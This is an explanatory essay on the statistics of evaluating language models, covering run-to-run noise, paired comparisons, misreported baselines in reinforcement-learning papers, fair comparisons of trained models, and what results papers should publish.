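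Averaging over repeated runs works especially well with pairing, which compares scores question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. With one run each and no pairing, two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval's 164 coding problems to be distinguishable. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

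Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a shortcut for removing the noise, unless users will run the model that way. Doing so can change the average score and make the result depend more on which questions the test happens to include. It also doesn't guarantee identical replies, since changing the batch size or the number or version of graphics processors can still alter them, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A small rounding difference at an early token can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

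In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models on maths tests 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the program samples. Scores for the same model varied by up to about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on the 40-problem AMC 2023. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

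Other settings had effects of similar size. Average scores changed by up to 15 points with temperature and by up to 8 with top_p, which limits the model to its most likely next tokens. Running one model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. One version of s1 scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. The two extra AIME problems that s1-32B solved in its best-known result are weak evidence for budget forcing because scores vary this much.

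Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one set-up. The table shows some that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The AIME figures are averages of ten runs, and the MATH500 figures of three.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
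| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. The gains from STILL-3 and FastCuRL were smaller on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which may mean their training had fitted the older problems too closely.

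Ten runs on the same 30 problems still don't replace a test with more problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its error bars, which cover different training runs on a fixed set of 90 coding problems.

Changing the prompt or temperature doesn't always make a measurable difference. When Epoch AI varied both for GPT-OSS on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be significant on 198 questions. Epoch AI found larger problems with the companies that host open models. Some returned empty or shortened replies, and some enforced lower token limits than they advertised. These faults would be more likely to affect a rethink template's longer replies, so both templates should use the same host at about the same time.

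### Copied baselines

Comparing a new score with an old published one combines the effects of all these differences. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers for this problem. They found that most of the papers reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developer or a standardized test had. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the developer's or standardized score for the starting model. One paper reported about 49% on MATH500 for a Qwen2.5-Math model that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured at 64.3%.

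A reader reasonably objected that a better set-up might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the gain unchanged. This possibility is the reason for testing all four combinations. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both models should be retested under one set-up, but to their knowledge the papers' developers hadn't released the trained models. Their analysis therefore shows that the evidence for the gains was weak, but it doesn't show that the gains were false.

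A lower baseline isn't always a mistake. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that Qwen3 scored lower under the paper's protocol than in Qwen's own report, and notes that the difference alone doesn't show an error in either. Whether or not there is an error, the remedy is to rerun the baseline alongside the new method.

### Comparing trained models

Training adds more ways for a comparison to go wrong. Both versions need to start from the same model and train on the same questions for the same number of steps, with equal effort put into tuning, including tuning their prompts. They also need the same number of correct solutions to imitate, which VL-Rethinker's comparison did not control for.

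Some of these conditions conflict. Rethink replies are longer, so training both versions for the same number of steps gives the rethink version more text to learn from. Matching the amount of text instead would give it fewer steps. The team should therefore match one quantity and report the other. Hu and colleagues trained each of their models to reproduce the same number of tokens, 8,192. But one set of runs had processed 67,889 tokens of written solutions, while the others had processed between 16,237 and 35,176 when they stopped early.

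Their experiments also lacked a positive control, a training run that should work. None of their methods beat the untrained model, but they never trained it on correct reference solutions with the same settings. So they couldn't tell whether the methods were poor or the settings would have made any training fail.

A team can also use the two-by-two test here, training one model with revision and one without, then testing each with and without a request to revise. If the model trained with revision does better even without the request, its first answers have improved. If it also gains more from the request than the other model does, training has probably improved its revisions.

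Each template needs more than one training run. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, retracts an earlier draft's claim that training couldn't teach a model to click a particular button, which was based on 14 failures in 14 tries. When one of the training methods was repeated with five random seeds, the five models made the click 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time in one test. A team that had trained only the fourth model would have concluded that the method didn't work.

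The team should also decide in advance which saved version of each model to test, or choose it using questions outside the test set. Picking each run's highest test score favours the method whose scores vary more.

### What should a paper publish?

Most of these checks are possible only if the researchers publish more than two accuracy figures. A useful paper would include:

- the full text of both templates, the processing code, the exact model version, and all sampling settings and length limits
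- how many prompts and settings the team tried for each template, and on which questions
- the scores for both templates under each kind of processing, with and without any answer probe
- the number of questions that only one template got right, in each direction, with a paired confidence interval and the number of runs
- the share of replies that were unreadable, cut off or lost to errors, which none of the 50 popular code repositories audited in *Rollout Cards* (2026) reported beside the score
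- the tokens each template read and wrote, and the number of calls to the model
- every reply and its score, so that others can apply a different extractor
- for trained models, the data, number of steps, results from every training run and, where possible, the models themselves
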